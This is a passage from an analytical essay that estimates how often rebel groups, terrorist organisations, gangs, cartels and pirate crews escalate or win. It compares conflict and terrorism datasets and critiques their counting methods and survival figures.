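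A rate of about 2% therefore looks reasonable for groups in the Armed Groups Dataset. The rate among all groups that form is lower, because that denominator also includes the small groups that failed and are missing from every list.

### Why the datasets do not join cleanly

Multiplying the rates for each stage assumes that groups pass through the stages in order. Most winners probably did, but François Bozizé's rebels took the capital of the Central African Republic in 2003 after a war that stayed below the threshold of 1,000 deaths a year. The calculation misses such victories, especially in the weakest states, where armies can collapse before many people die in battle.

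The datasets also count different units. Malone counts groups paired with states, RAND counts insurgencies, and UCDP's main dataset counts conflicts. At least seven rebel parties fought the Afghan government in the 1980s, which RAND would count as one insurgency and Malone as several groups. If the average war had two rebel groups and only one of them ended up in power, the 2.2% would drop to 1.1%. Coalitions that win together would raise the figure.

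Following a single group can also be misleading, because the group that starts a war may lose even if the rebels win. The Eritrean Liberation Front began the war for Eritrea in 1961, but the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which had broken away from it and driven it out of the country, won the war thirty years later.

In El Salvador, several small groups united as the FMLN around the start of the civil war. Kreutz explains that when groups form such an alliance, UCDP gives the old party the outcome "actor ceases to exist", citing El Salvador in 1981 as an example. An analyst who read that code as failure would miss that these organisations went on to fight the government until a negotiated peace in 1992.

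Recorded victories also need checking. UCDP treats the National Salvation Front, which ousted the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, as a rebel group that won. Ceaușescu's remaining forces then became the rebels for two days, until the new government defeated them. The file on pairs of opponents therefore lists a rebel victory and a government victory in the same week, both won by the Front, while the file on whole conflicts lists one rebel victory. Both entries follow UCDP's rules, but the Front took over during a popular uprising, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of a group with a dozen fighters.

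Researchers can agree on what happened in a war and still classify its outcome differently. Kreutz compared UCDP's outcomes for wars between states with those in an older dataset on interstate disputes. Of the 54 endings he could match, 40 (74%) were in equivalent categories. Civil war outcomes are harder to classify because rebels often have no capital to surrender and no government to sign for them. Kreutz found no equally detailed dataset on how civil wars end, and most of the alternatives covered only wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year.

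These problems create more uncertainty than sampling error does. If the 1,274 pairings were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 6.1% would run from about 5% to 7.5%. Choosing RAND's 36% over UCDP's "at most 9%" changes the result far more. Collecting more groups would not settle which figure to use, but a single dataset could settle it by following each group from its first attack to its end.

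### How long escalation takes

*Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* found that about 42% of the groups that reached large-scale civil war had fewer than 25 battle deaths in their first year. The groups that later formed the FMLN carried out mostly small attacks for several years.

That figure is the share of wars that started quietly, but a government watching a quiet group needs to know how many quiet groups later go to war. Applying the 42% to Rubin and Malone's 78 large wars gives a rough answer. About 33 of them would have started quietly, and the other 45 would have passed 25 deaths in their first year. Nobody has published how many of the smaller conflicts started fast, so the table below can only give a range for the number of groups in each row.

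| First year | Groups | Later reached 1,000 deaths in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 deaths | 1,047 to 1,229 | 33 | about 3% |
| 25 deaths or more | 45 to 227 | 45 | at least 20% |

A violent first year is a serious warning. If a group's first year is quiet, its risk of ever reaching 1,000 deaths in a year falls by about half, from 6.1% to about 3%. This calculation assumes that Malone's earlier work used "large-scale" to mean that threshold, which may not be exactly right. If the term meant 25 deaths, the risk of ever reaching that level also falls by about half, from 20.4% to about 10%.

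But the quiet row includes groups that broke up within months. If half of the quiet groups were gone by the end of the year, one that still existed would have a 5% or 6% chance of reaching 1,000 deaths, about the same as on the day it formed, even though it had killed so few people. This estimate depends heavily on how many groups disappear in their first year, which cannot be calculated from the Armed Groups Dataset because it has no dates for changes in violence.

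The time from war to victory is usually longer. Connable and Libicki found that modern insurgencies last about ten years.

### Recent victories

Rebels have won two well-known victories since these datasets ended. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham replaced Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December 2024. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes Assad's fall as unexpected and rapid after 13 years of civil war. ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2024) says that no one had foreseen it happening that December, but that it was not surprising because dictatorships are fragile.

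Two victories in four years may make rebels look newly formidable, and the headline figures seem to support that impression. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, and 13 wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. *UCDP* (2025) reported 61 conflicts for 2024 and 59 for 2023.

The increase in conflicts since 2023 came from conflicts between states, which rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 57 conflicts between governments and rebels in each of the three years. WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* confirms that the other conflicts in 2025 were all between governments and rebels. The high death toll in 2025 is also a poor measure of rebel violence, because the war between Russia and Ukraine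 caused about 62% of the world's battle deaths that year.

At least one of the 13 wars, the one in Ukraine, was between states. That leaves at most 12 wars among the 57 internal conflicts, or 21%. Rubin and Malone's figures gave 30% for the same step, but Rubin and Malone counted a group if it reached 1,000 deaths in any year of its existence. The share that reaches that level in a single given year will nearly always be lower.

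HTS won one of the 57 internal conflicts in 2024, or 1.8%. Using that year alone selects on the outcome, because people remember it for the fall of a government. No rebel group took a national capital in 2023, so the two years together give one victory in 114 conflict-years, or 0.9% a year. At that rate, a conflict that lasted ten years would have about an 8% chance of ending in a rebel takeover. Multiplying that by the 20.4% of groups that reach a conflict gives 1.7%. This agrees with the earlier estimate partly by luck, since one more victory in either year would have doubled the result.

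Neither winner was a new group. The Taliban had already governed most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, so its return is better evidence about the prospects of an ousted regime than about those of a small band starting from nothing. HTS formed in a 2017 merger, but its main component descended from the Nusra Front, which announced itself in January 2012. In data that end in 2012, the Taliban is still at war and the Nusra Front is less than a year old.

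## Measuring how long terrorist groups last and how they end

The Armed Groups Dataset cannot show how many groups disappear within a year of forming, but terrorism researchers have tried to measure this using databases of attacks. A single bombing that kills nobody can be enough for a group to be included, so these databases cover many groups that no list of civil wars would. They also include lone attackers who claimed a bombing on behalf of an organisation that did not exist.

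None of the large datasets supports the claim that 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year. The figure was standard for years, but it began as one scholar's guess.

### Rapoport's 90%

In a 1992 encyclopedia article, the political scientist David Rapoport guessed that among modern terrorist groups, "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year". He added that nearly half of the rest were gone by their tenth year. He was contrasting modern groups with longer-lived ancient ones, and no one had yet compiled a global dataset of terrorist groups.

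Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, traced how later writers used the 90 percent figure. Dozens of studies repeated it, as did Bruce Hoffman's well-known book *Inside Terrorism*. Some writers gave no source, and one credited Rapoport with "well over 90 percent". Rapoport narrowed the claim to left-wing groups in the 2004 edition of the encyclopedia, but most of the scholars who cited him did not notice.

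Phillips then checked the claim against the eight largest global datasets. Jones and Libicki compiled one for RAND in *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008). Gaibulloev and Sandler built another, partly from the RAND list, in *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations* (2012). The rest came from Jodi Vittori; Brock Blomberg and colleagues; Laura Dugan; Joseph Young and Dugan; Erin Miller; and Phillips himself. Several of the datasets used the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which records individual attacks since 1970.

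| Dataset | Groups | Source of data | Lasted a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 648 | RAND | 25% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 586 | RAND, Jones and Libicki | 26% |
| Phillips | 633 | RAND and GTD | 28% |
| Vittori | 100, sampled from 897 | RAND | 59% |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 1,414 | ITERATE (international attacks only) | 67% |
| Young and Dugan | 2,223 | GTD | 68% |
| Miller | 2,437 | GTD | 71% |
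| Dugan | 2,013 | GTD | 74% |

Phillips offers the mean, 52%, as a rough guide, but no dataset has a rate between 28% and 59%. Three of the eight datasets are also versions of the same database, the GTD, so a fourth version would raise the mean without adding new information about terrorism. The rates fall into two groups, at about a quarter and about two-thirds, and it is more useful to ask why they differ than to average them.

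Rapoport's narrower claim about left-wing groups is no better supported. In all four datasets that record ideology, left-wing groups had the highest first-year failure rate of the main types, but their rate ranged from 29% to 67%.

### Why the datasets disagree

The three datasets with the lowest rates all draw on RAND's data, and the three with the highest all use the GTD. RAND's database recorded only international incidents until 1998, as Jones and Libicki acknowledge in a footnote, so a small group that bombed targets in its own country in 1975 and then collapsed could easily be missing from it.

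The datasets with low rates also list far fewer groups. Phillips thinks shorter lists are most likely to miss small, short-lived groups, and excluding the three shorter lists raises the mean to 68%. This is left truncation again, and it makes terrorist groups look more durable than they are.

Missing groups can't explain the whole difference, though. Vittori also used RAND's data, but her rate was 59%, compared with Jones and Libicki's 25%. Even if her 897 groups included all 648 of theirs, and the other 249 all died within a year, their rate would rise to only 46%. Sampling error could account for some of the remaining gap, since she examined only 100 groups, but the researchers probably also dated groups differently. Jones and Libicki give only calendar years, so a group that they date to 1999–2000, such as Greece's Anarchist Faction, could have lasted two weeks or nearly two years.

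The longer lists also have errors, which mostly make groups look shorter-lived than they were. Gaibulloev and Sandler point out that some earlier studies, including the one by Blomberg and colleagues, treated a pause in attacks of one to three years as the end of a group, and counted the group as new if it came back. A group that carried out one attack in 1980 and another in 1985 would be counted as two groups that each ended within a year. The Basque separatist group ETA and Peru's Shining Path both suspended attacks for a year or more without disbanding.

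Datasets can also count one group more than once. RAND's data list the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba under three spellings, and Gaibulloev and Sandler corrected such duplicates by hand. Phillips adds that the larger datasets may count cells as separate groups and that the Global Terrorism Database includes drug cartels.

For a group that has just carried out its first attack, a first-year failure rate of 60% or 70% is probably closer to the truth than 25%. The short lists leave out too many of the groups that matter most here. Duplicates inflate the higher figure, but that figure also excludes groups that the police broke up before they attacked anyone.

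Given those omissions, Rapoport could still be right about all the groups that form. In Miller's data, about 707 of the 2,437 groups lasted more than a year. If those 707 were only 10% of the true total, about 4,600 more groups must have died unrecorded in their first year, or 1.9 for every group on the list. Lewis found a gap of about that size between her African list and UCDP/PRIO. The GTD should miss fewer groups, because it has no minimum number of deaths. The 90% figure therefore looks too high, but the eight datasets rule it out only for the groups they contain.

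These first-year rates also help narrow the earlier estimate for groups that survive a quiet first year. Their chance of later reaching 1,000 battle deaths in a year is about 4% if a quarter of the quiet groups collapse during that first year, and about 11% if 74% do.

### Surviving for ten years

Phillips also gives figures for Rapoport's less famous claim, about groups that survive their first year. Combining them with the first-year rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all groups that reach their tenth year.

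| Source | Survived the first year | Of those, gone before year ten | Share of all groups reaching year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's guess | 10% | nearly half | just over 5% |
| Dugan | 26% | 78% | 6% |
| Jones and Libicki | 75% | 62% | 29% |
| Phillips | 72% | 58% | 30% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 74% | 35% | 48% |

Rapoport's two guesses together imply almost the same ten-year survival rate as Dugan's data. He expected more groups to end in the first year than the data show and fewer to end in the next nine, and these differences nearly cancel out.

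The 48% figure deserves little trust. Gaibulloev and Sandler took their groups' start and end dates from Jones and Libicki, so the two lists should not differ so much. The difference most likely comes from young groups that were still active when the data ended. Data that end in 2007 cannot show whether a group founded in 2003 survived ten years, and Phillips warns that a proper test would have to leave such groups out.

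### How 648 groups ended

Most survival studies record whether a group ended but not how. Jones and Libicki recorded both for groups active between 1968 and 2006. They dated each group's end to the earliest evidence that it had disappeared or given up terrorism, and chose the one cause that seemed to matter most.

| Outcome by 2006 | Groups | Share of the 268 | Share of all 648 |
|---|---|---|---|
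| Turned to politics or nonviolence | 114 | 43% | 18% |
| Broken by police and intelligence work | 107 | 40% | 17% |
| Won | 27 | 10% | 4% |
| Defeated by military force | 20 | 7% | 3% |
| Splintered | 136 | left out | 21% |
| Still active | 244 | left out | 38% |

The book's headline percentages are shares of the 268 groups that ended without splintering. The 27 groups that won are 10% of those, but only 4% of the full list. Readers could easily mistake the 10% figure for any terrorist group's chance of winning.

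Jones and Libicki left out the splintered groups because most of their members carried on with terrorism elsewhere, which makes sense for a study of what stops terrorism. But a success rate should count these groups as failures, because they fell apart before reaching their goals. Including them gives 27 winners out of 404, or 6.7%. The 244 active groups could still have won or failed, so the 4% is the share that had won by 2006, and the share that would eventually win could only be the same or higher. Survival analysis can account for the active groups without guessing their outcomes.

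The largest category, politics, includes both El Salvador's FMLN, which became a legal party, and a group that bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995 to protest the imprisonment of the American journalist Mumia Abu-Jamal. Jones and Libicki say that the second group's members switched to nonviolent civic action, but the members may instead have lost interest or carried out later attacks under another name.

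The overall percentages for policing and military force mostly reflect how small most terrorist groups are, so they are weak evidence about how to defeat a strong one. Nearly two-thirds of the groups on Jones and Libicki's list had fewer than 100 members, and governments rarely send an army after a group that small. Jones and Libicki used the gap between 40% for policing and 7% for military force to argue that the United States should rely on policing against al-Qaeda, but by their own account, policing almost never ended groups with more than 1,000 members.

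### What counted as victory

Jones and Libicki counted a victory when a group stopped because its aims had been met, whether or not its attacks had helped. They say terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of these cases.

Some of the 27 victories are uncontroversial. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front won a war and founded a state. South Africa's African National Congress (ANC) took up violence in the 1960s, became a legal party in 1990 and won the presidency in 1994.

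Others are hard to defend. The Armenian Resistance Group counts as a winner because Armenia became independent when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the list shows the group operating only in 1995. The Action Front for the Liberation of the Baltic Countries was active in France in 1977, 14 years before the Baltic countries regained their independence. The Eritrean Liberation Front also counts as a winner, although its rival had driven it out of Eritrea about a decade before the war ended.

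At least five of the 27 winners never reached 100 members. One was the Extraditables, a name that Pablo Escobar and other Colombian drug traffickers used in a violent campaign against extradition to the United States. Colombia's 1991 constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens. This was a real concession, but the group's membership count understates its strength, because the traffickers had the cartels' money and gunmen behind them.

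The count also leaves out some groups that came close to winning or did win. Nepal's Maoists had more than 10,000 members and fought the government from 1996 to 2006. They appear under politics because they signed a peace deal, but they won the most seats in the 2008 election, and the new assembly abolished the monarchy. Hamas was still active in 2006, so it could not count as a winner, even though it had won the Palestinian parliamentary election that January.

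The 4% is therefore a poor measure of how many groups had the power to threaten a state. Size is another rough measure. Thirty of the 648 groups (4.6%) had more than 10,000 members at their peak, and more than a quarter of those won. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won. But size can also be misleading. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is listed among the largest groups, yet the police broke it up.

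The 4% win rate is compatible with the earlier estimate that about 2% of recorded armed groups take control of a state, because many of the 27 winners wanted much less than that. Some of them achieved their aims after doing little.

### Other counts of success

Cronin (2010) used the same family of RAND data but selected groups differently. She started with more than 800 groups and kept the 457 that had run sustained campaigns of attacks on noncombatants for political ends. These groups lasted between five and nine years on average. A review of her book *How Terrorism Ends* in the newspaper The National gives the average as about eight years and reports that about 5% of the groups achieved their goals.

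This success rate covers only groups that had already sustained a campaign. Five percent of the 457 is about 23 groups. If none of the groups she left out succeeded, the rate for all 800 would be just under 3%. Her average lifespan also does not predict how long a new group will last, because her criteria excluded groups that made one attack and vanished.

Only about 18% of Cronin's groups ever negotiated over their main aims, and those that did lasted 20 to 25 years on average. This could be because longer-lived groups have more time to start negotiating, rather than talks keeping groups alive. Cronin found no clear sign that negotiating prolonged campaigns or that refusing to negotiate shortened them once groups had survived five or six years. Few talks failed outright, but very few groups got what they wanted from them.

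In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms measured success by policy objective rather than by group. He examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. They achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed.

The State Department's list is an unrepresentative sample for estimating a success rate. It contains groups that the US government considered threats in the years after 2001, so it leaves out small groups that had already collapsed, which makes success look more common. It also leaves out groups like the ANC that had already won and stopped fighting, which makes success look rarer. With only three successes, there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

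### Which groups last, and what has happened since

Gaibulloev and Sandler estimated the chance that a group still operating in a given year would end that year. Of their 586 groups, 371 had ended by 2007. Groups lasted longer if they were large, had bases in several countries and used a variety of attacks. Groups that relied more on international attacks ended sooner, perhaps because crossing borders exposes members to arrest and provokes powerful governments.

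Jones and Libicki found that only a group's size had much connection with how long it lasted. Size accounted for 32% of the variation in duration, and adding all their other factors raised this to just 34%. They also warned that lasting longer may be what makes groups large, because a group that survives for 20 years has more time to recruit. *Reputation Building as a Strategy for Terror Group Survival* (2021) argues that the quality of recruits matters as well as the number. Groups that coerce people into joining may gain many members but few committed ones, and so die sooner.

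The two older studies differ on whether religious groups last longer than others. Gaibulloev and Sandler found that they do, while Jones and Libicki found no link between ideology and duration in their statistical analysis. Jones and Libicki's simpler counts do suggest a link, since 62% of all the groups had ended by 2006 but only 32% of the religious groups had.

Jones and Libicki also reported that no religious group that had ended since 1968 had won, and they put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government at close to zero. The first finding was weaker than it sounded even then, because it covered only groups that had ended and so excluded the Taliban, who were still fighting to return to power. The Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria have both won since.

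The Syrian case also shows a problem with excluding splintered groups. Jones and Libicki count a group as splintered if its members go on to form a new one, so they would have excluded the Nusra Front from their percentages once it merged in 2017, seven years before its successor took the capital. Of the 45 religious groups that had ended by 2006, they excluded 26 as splintered.

Other groups active in 2006 have since ended in different ways. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, Colombia's FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016, and ETA disbanded in 2018.

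### Whether survival is success

A group that lasts 30 years has survived far longer than most, but it may not have achieved any of its political aims. In *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), Abrahms distinguishes a group's "outcome goals", its stated political demands, from its "process goals", such as attracting members and holding them together. He argues that terrorism often helps with the process goals but makes the political demands harder to achieve. Cronin likewise concludes in her book that keeping the organisation alive comes to matter more than the cause.

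Members who value comradeship or income may consider it enough of a success if their group survives. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, similarly argues that scholars overlook ways terrorism can be effective, such as strengthening the organisation that uses it.

A group's long survival is weak evidence that it threatens a state, because groups that never came close to power have often lasted a long time too. The Abu Nidal Organization lasted 28 years without starting a civil war, and ETA lasted about 60 years without winning an independent Basque state. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front took 21 years to win, so a government watching it in its fifteenth year could have mistaken it for another group that would survive but never succeed. The number of fighters it had by then would have been a better warning than its age.

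Long-lived groups can do serious harm without winning. Al-Qaeda has never taken over a government, but it killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. In a success rate based on victories, it would count as a failure or an unfinished case. Anyone mainly concerned with mass killing needs to count attacks above a stated death toll instead of the share of groups that won.

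## Estimating rates for gangs, cartels and pirate crews

Nobody has compiled a global dataset of criminal groups, whereas terrorism researchers can compare eight for their field. Any estimate of how often gangs or cartels escalate therefore has to start from a local count and a short list of cases known to have grown. These estimates are very rough. Even in Mexico, which has unusually good records, the estimated share of criminal groups that forced a major concession or captured a public institution ranges from 0.3% to 9% under reasonable assumptions.

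### Counting American gangs

From 1996 to 2012, an annual survey asked American police forces how many youth gangs were active in their areas. The National Gang Center's *Measuring the Extent of Gang Problems* gives national estimates of 30,800 gangs in 1996, 20,100 in 2003 and 30,700 in 2012. The gangs had about 850,000 members in 2012, an average of 28 each. The survey was the only national source on gang trends, but its figures are rough because police forces had no agreed definition of a gang.

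Very few of these gangs can have been involved in violence on the scale that conflict researchers record. Police forces in the survey reported 2,363 gang-related homicides in 2012. UCDP records fighting between two gangs once it kills 25 people in a year (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP Non-state Conflict Codebook*), so at most 94 pairs of gangs could have reached that level. Those pairs would include at most 188 gangs, or 0.6% of the total. The true maximum is a little higher because some police forces did not report homicides, but many of the killings must have been in feuds that killed far fewer than 25 people.

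The violence was also concentrated in a few places. Chicago and Los Angeles accounted for about a quarter of the gang homicides in 2011 and 2012, while around three-quarters of police forces in small cities and rural counties where gangs were present reported no gang homicides. A national rate would badly understate the danger from a new gang in Chicago and overstate it for one in a small town.

The denominator of an escalation rate should be the number of gangs that existed over the whole period. The survey's annual counts, which averaged about 27,000 active gangs, show only how many existed at one time. The total also depends on how quickly gangs disappear and new ones replace them. If the number of active gangs is roughly steady, the number formed each year is the number active divided by their average lifespan.

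| Average lifespan | New gangs a year | Gangs that existed at some point in 1996–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27,000 | about 463,000 |
| 3 years | 9,000 | about 175,000 |
| 10 years | 2,700 | about 74,000 |

MS-13 and the 18th Street gang came closer to threatening a state than any other American street gangs, but they did so abroad. Both began in Los Angeles and spread to El Salvador, largely through deportations. In 2012 they agreed to a truce, and the government moved their leaders to less restrictive prisons. Two gangs out of the totals in the table would be a rate between one in 37,000 and one in 230,000. Both gangs formed well before 1996, so they don't properly belong in those totals, but starting the count in the 1960s would add far more failures than successes.

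### How long gangs last

Gang lifespans are hard to measure partly because many researchers define a gang as a group that has already lasted for some time. A group of teenagers that robs people for three weeks and then breaks up may therefore never count as a gang. Researchers who spend months observing gangs also tend to choose the ones that last.

*One Gang Dies, Another Gains?* avoids this problem by using Montreal police records from 2001 to 2009. The researchers began with 261 men whom the police had identified as members of Haitian street gangs, traced who had been arrested or stopped with whom, and used an algorithm to find clusters of associates. They divided the nine years into three equal periods and counted a group as surviving from one period to the next if enough of the same people were still together.

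The researchers excluded pairs of people, as well as groups that first appeared in the last period. This left 327 groups, with an average of 18 members. Of these, 80% appeared in only one three-year period, and 6% appeared in all three. Larger groups tended to last longer.

The 6% understates long survival because groups that first appeared in the second period could not appear in all three. If half of the 327 groups started in the first period, about 12% of those lasted into the third. The method also counts a gang as ended if all its members change, even if its name and territory stay the same. But the police records miss groups whose members police never arrested or stopped. These groups were probably short-lived, so leaving them out would overstate survival.

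An average lifespan of three years or less therefore looks plausible for loose criminal groups. The average may be ten years for gangs with a name and a reputation, though a few have lasted much longer. Chicago's Gangster Disciples have survived for more than half a century.

### Mexico's criminal groups

Mexico's criminal groups are more useful for this purpose because several have clearly gained power over public officials. Counts of these groups vary widely. According to Borderland Beat (2022), a blog that tracks the drug war, the attorney general's office listed 37 in 2019, while a 2020 study by the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, found 197.

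Crisis Group's *Crime in Pieces* uses the blog's posts to identify at least 543 armed groups that operated between mid-2009 and late 2020. Most were criminal, though the total includes some vigilantes and a few groups with political aims. The number of criminal groups active at one time rose from 76 in 2010 to 205 in late 2020.

Blogs are useful here because gangs threaten and kill Mexican journalists, and many newspapers censor themselves. In an earlier version of the data, Crisis Group found that only about half of 463 criminal groups had appeared in *El Universal*, a major national newspaper. But an anonymous blog post may report a gang that doesn't exist.

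The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has recognised nine of the groups as major drug-trafficking organisations. By late 2020, at least five of the nine no longer operated as unified organisations.

| List | Groups | Major organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's office, 2019 | 37 | at most 4 | 11% |
| Crisis Group, active in late 2020 | 205 | at most 4 | 2.0% |
| Crisis Group, active at any time from mid-2009 to late 2020 | 543 | 9 | 1.7% |

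The official list is clearly unsuitable for judging a new gang. A group probably had to be fairly important before federal prosecutors listed it.

The longer list is also flawed because many of its entries are pieces of other entries. Crisis Group classes 212 of the groups as cells aligned with a larger organisation, and 70 of these are past or present cells of the Sinaloa Cartel. At least 107 more groups began as splinters. The nine major organisations make up 2.7% of the list if the cells are excluded, and about 4% if the splinters are excluded too.

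Arrests and killings of leaders make the problem worse. After Mexican marines killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva in 2009, his organisation broke into several groups that fought one another. Adding these small groups to the list lowered the apparent rate of escalation, although the chances of somebody founding a new gang had not changed.

The 1.7% is also too high as a forecast for a new group, because most of the nine were already powerful in 2009. Only two, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) and the Knights Templar, formed around 2010 or 2011. Roughly 467 groups on the list were not yet active in 2010, so the rate for new groups is about 0.4%. Both inherited people and smuggling routes from older organisations.

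Excluding the major organisations, cells and splinters leaves about 215 groups. None became a major trafficking organisation in those eleven years. The Santa Rosa de Lima Cartel, which stole fuel, came closest, but soldiers and police captured its leader in August 2020. When none of *n* cases reaches an outcome, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so the true rate for groups starting from nothing could be as high as 1.4%. This assumes the 215 groups resemble a random sample, which they may not.

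### Why battle deaths are a poor measure of criminal power

Battle deaths are a rough but usable sign of escalation for rebels, and a much weaker one for criminals, because most large-scale criminal violence is against other criminals. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* takes this point from the political scientist Benjamin Lessing, who found that when cartels fight the state, they are usually defending themselves.

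In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), Lessing describes two ways cartels can use violence to change how a government treats them. They can attack the public or senior officials until the government changes a law, as Pablo Escobar did over extradition. More often they threaten the police officer or judge who handles their case. An officer who expects to be shot if he refuses a bribe will accept a smaller one, and if he accepts, the cartel doesn't need to carry out the threat.

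A cartel that captures an institution completely may therefore leave no deaths to count. Genaro García Luna ran Mexico's federal police as security minister from 2006 to 2012 while taking bribes from the Sinaloa Cartel. An American jury convicted him in 2023. Anyone measuring the cartel's power by its attacks on federal police would have missed one of its greatest successes. A list of captured institutions compiled before his arrest in 2019 would probably have omitted the federal police.

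UCDP's separate figures for non-state conflict include fights between criminal groups. UCDP recorded 75 non-state conflicts and 20,900 deaths from them in 2023, and its researchers at Uppsala University said that in recent years this violence had been almost entirely between gangs and cartels. Fighting between two gangs in Marseille reached the 25-death threshold that year and became the first gang conflict recorded in Europe. No pair of gangs in Sweden reached the threshold, despite a long wave of gang killings there.

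These figures are good evidence of how deadly gang wars are, but much weaker evidence of the groups' power over a state. In Marseille, the deaths came from two gangs fighting each other, and neither could seriously threaten the French government.

Fighters are also hard to tell from bystanders. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) singles out organised crime as an area where the distinction between civilians and combatants is often unclear. A man shot at a market stall may have been a dealer, a lookout or a customer.

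Deaths can fall as a criminal group grows stronger. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a Brazilian prison gang that came to dominate crime in São Paulo, helped turn the city from Brazil's murder capital into one of its safest, according to *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (2025). Once a single group controls a market, it has fewer rivals to kill and good reason to keep the police away. Uppsala University reports that deaths from non-state conflict fell to about 14,500 in 2025, the lowest total since 2013, and DW notes an especially large fall in killings between Mexican cartels. These declines are hard to interpret because the cartels may have become weaker, or some of them may have defeated their rivals.

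Control of territory is a better measure, but it is too common to help much in identifying dangerous groups. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* uses a 2020 survey that asked people in 18 countries whether criminal groups operated where they lived and what those groups did. About 14% of respondents said the groups kept order or reduced crime there. The study estimates that this represents 77 million to 101 million people, and argues that the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because interviewers had trouble reaching places under tight gang control.

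The groups running these neighbourhoods rarely challenge the state militarily, and they were more likely to govern where the state was relatively strong, measured by things like police stations, schools and hospitals. An essay in LASA Forum describes the usual arrangement, in which the police can enter when they choose but seldom stay long. Whether that counts as holding territory "against the government's will" is debatable. Most of Medellín's several hundred street gangs govern a few blocks. If governing a few blocks is enough, well over half of the city's gangs have escalated, but if a gang must also be able to keep the police out, hardly any have.

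### A low, a middle and a high estimate

For criminal groups, it makes most sense to estimate how often they reach the fifth outcome on the ladder, forcing major concessions or capturing institutions. The estimate below is the share of armed groups active in Mexico between mid-2009 and late 2020 that ever did either.

The low estimate counts only three groups, each with strong public evidence of power over a state or national government. The Sinaloa Cartel bribed García Luna, and in 2019 its gunmen forced the government to release one of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's sons after soldiers had captured him. The H-2 cartel, an offshoot of the Beltrán Leyva Organisation, had Nayarit's state attorney general on its payroll, who admitted this in an American court in 2019. The Knights Templar extorted money from town halls across Michoacán until the federal government took over security in the state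 in 2014. The denominator is double the number of groups on Crisis Group's list, on the assumption that the list misses as many groups as it includes, much as *El Universal* missed half the groups on an earlier list.

The middle estimate uses the list unchanged and assumes that all nine major organisations captured something important. That assumption is a guess, but they would have struggled to move drugs across whole states for years without bribing senior officials.

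The high estimate raises the number to 30 by including small groups that captured a town government or its police. Nobody has counted such groups, so 30 is only a plausible round number. The best-known example is Guerreros Unidos. In Iguala in 2014, police officers working with the group seized 43 student teachers, who then disappeared. The high estimate also drops the 212 cells, treating them as parts of larger organisations.

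| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that escalated | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| All groups | 1,086 | 543 | 331 |
| Share that escalated | 0.3% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The high estimate is about 33 times the low one, mostly because of how escalation is defined. Counting 30 successes instead of 3 raises the rate from 0.6% to 5.5% when the denominator is fixed at 543. Using the shortest list of groups instead of the longest raises it from 0.8% to 2.7% when the number of successes is fixed at nine. Deciding whether a captured town police force counts as escalation, and finding out how many such cases there are, would narrow the range much more than better lists of small gangs would.

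The middle figure is close to the rough 2% of recorded armed groups that took control of a state, but the two are not directly comparable because none of the Mexican groups replaced the government, and almost none tried. The estimate also describes groups active in those years, some of them decades old. For a newly formed gang, the 0.4% rate at which new Mexican groups became major organisations is a better starting point.

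### Atlantic and Somali pirates

Pirate crews are a useful comparison because they too wanted money and two waves of piracy left fairly good records. The first was in the Atlantic, after the end of the War of the Spanish Succession in 1713 put thousands of sailors out of work. The historian Marcus Rediker estimates that between 4,500 and 5,500 people turned pirate from 1716 to 1726, with 1,000 to 2,000 at sea at any one time for most of that period. The average crew had about 80 members, so 5,000 pirates would make about 63 crews.

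With 1,000 to 2,000 pirates active at a time and 5,000 over eleven years, the arithmetic used for gangs gives an average career of roughly two to four years. The famous captains had less time in command. Edward Teach, known as Blackbeard, lasted about two years before a naval force killed him in November 1718. Bartholomew Roberts, who captured some 400 vessels, lasted less than three, and the British hanged 52 of his men after his death in 1722.

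Rediker estimates that at least 400 pirates were executed, and probably 500 to 600, or around one in ten. Others drowned, died of disease, accepted a royal pardon or went back to ordinary sailing, and most of them left little trace because they never stood trial.

No Atlantic pirate crew grew into a lasting power. Blackbeard blockaded Charleston for several days in 1718 and obtained a chest of medicine as ransom. If none of 63 crews escalated, the 95% confidence interval for the escalation rate still extends to about 5%.

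Pirate crews came closest to success collectively, in the port of Nassau in the Bahamas, which they dominated for several years until a new British governor arrived in July 1718 with warships and an offer of pardons. This could count as holding territory, and the pardon could even count as a concession, although the pirates who accepted it had to give up piracy. But many crews shared the base, so crediting each of them with capturing it would count one event as a dozen successes.

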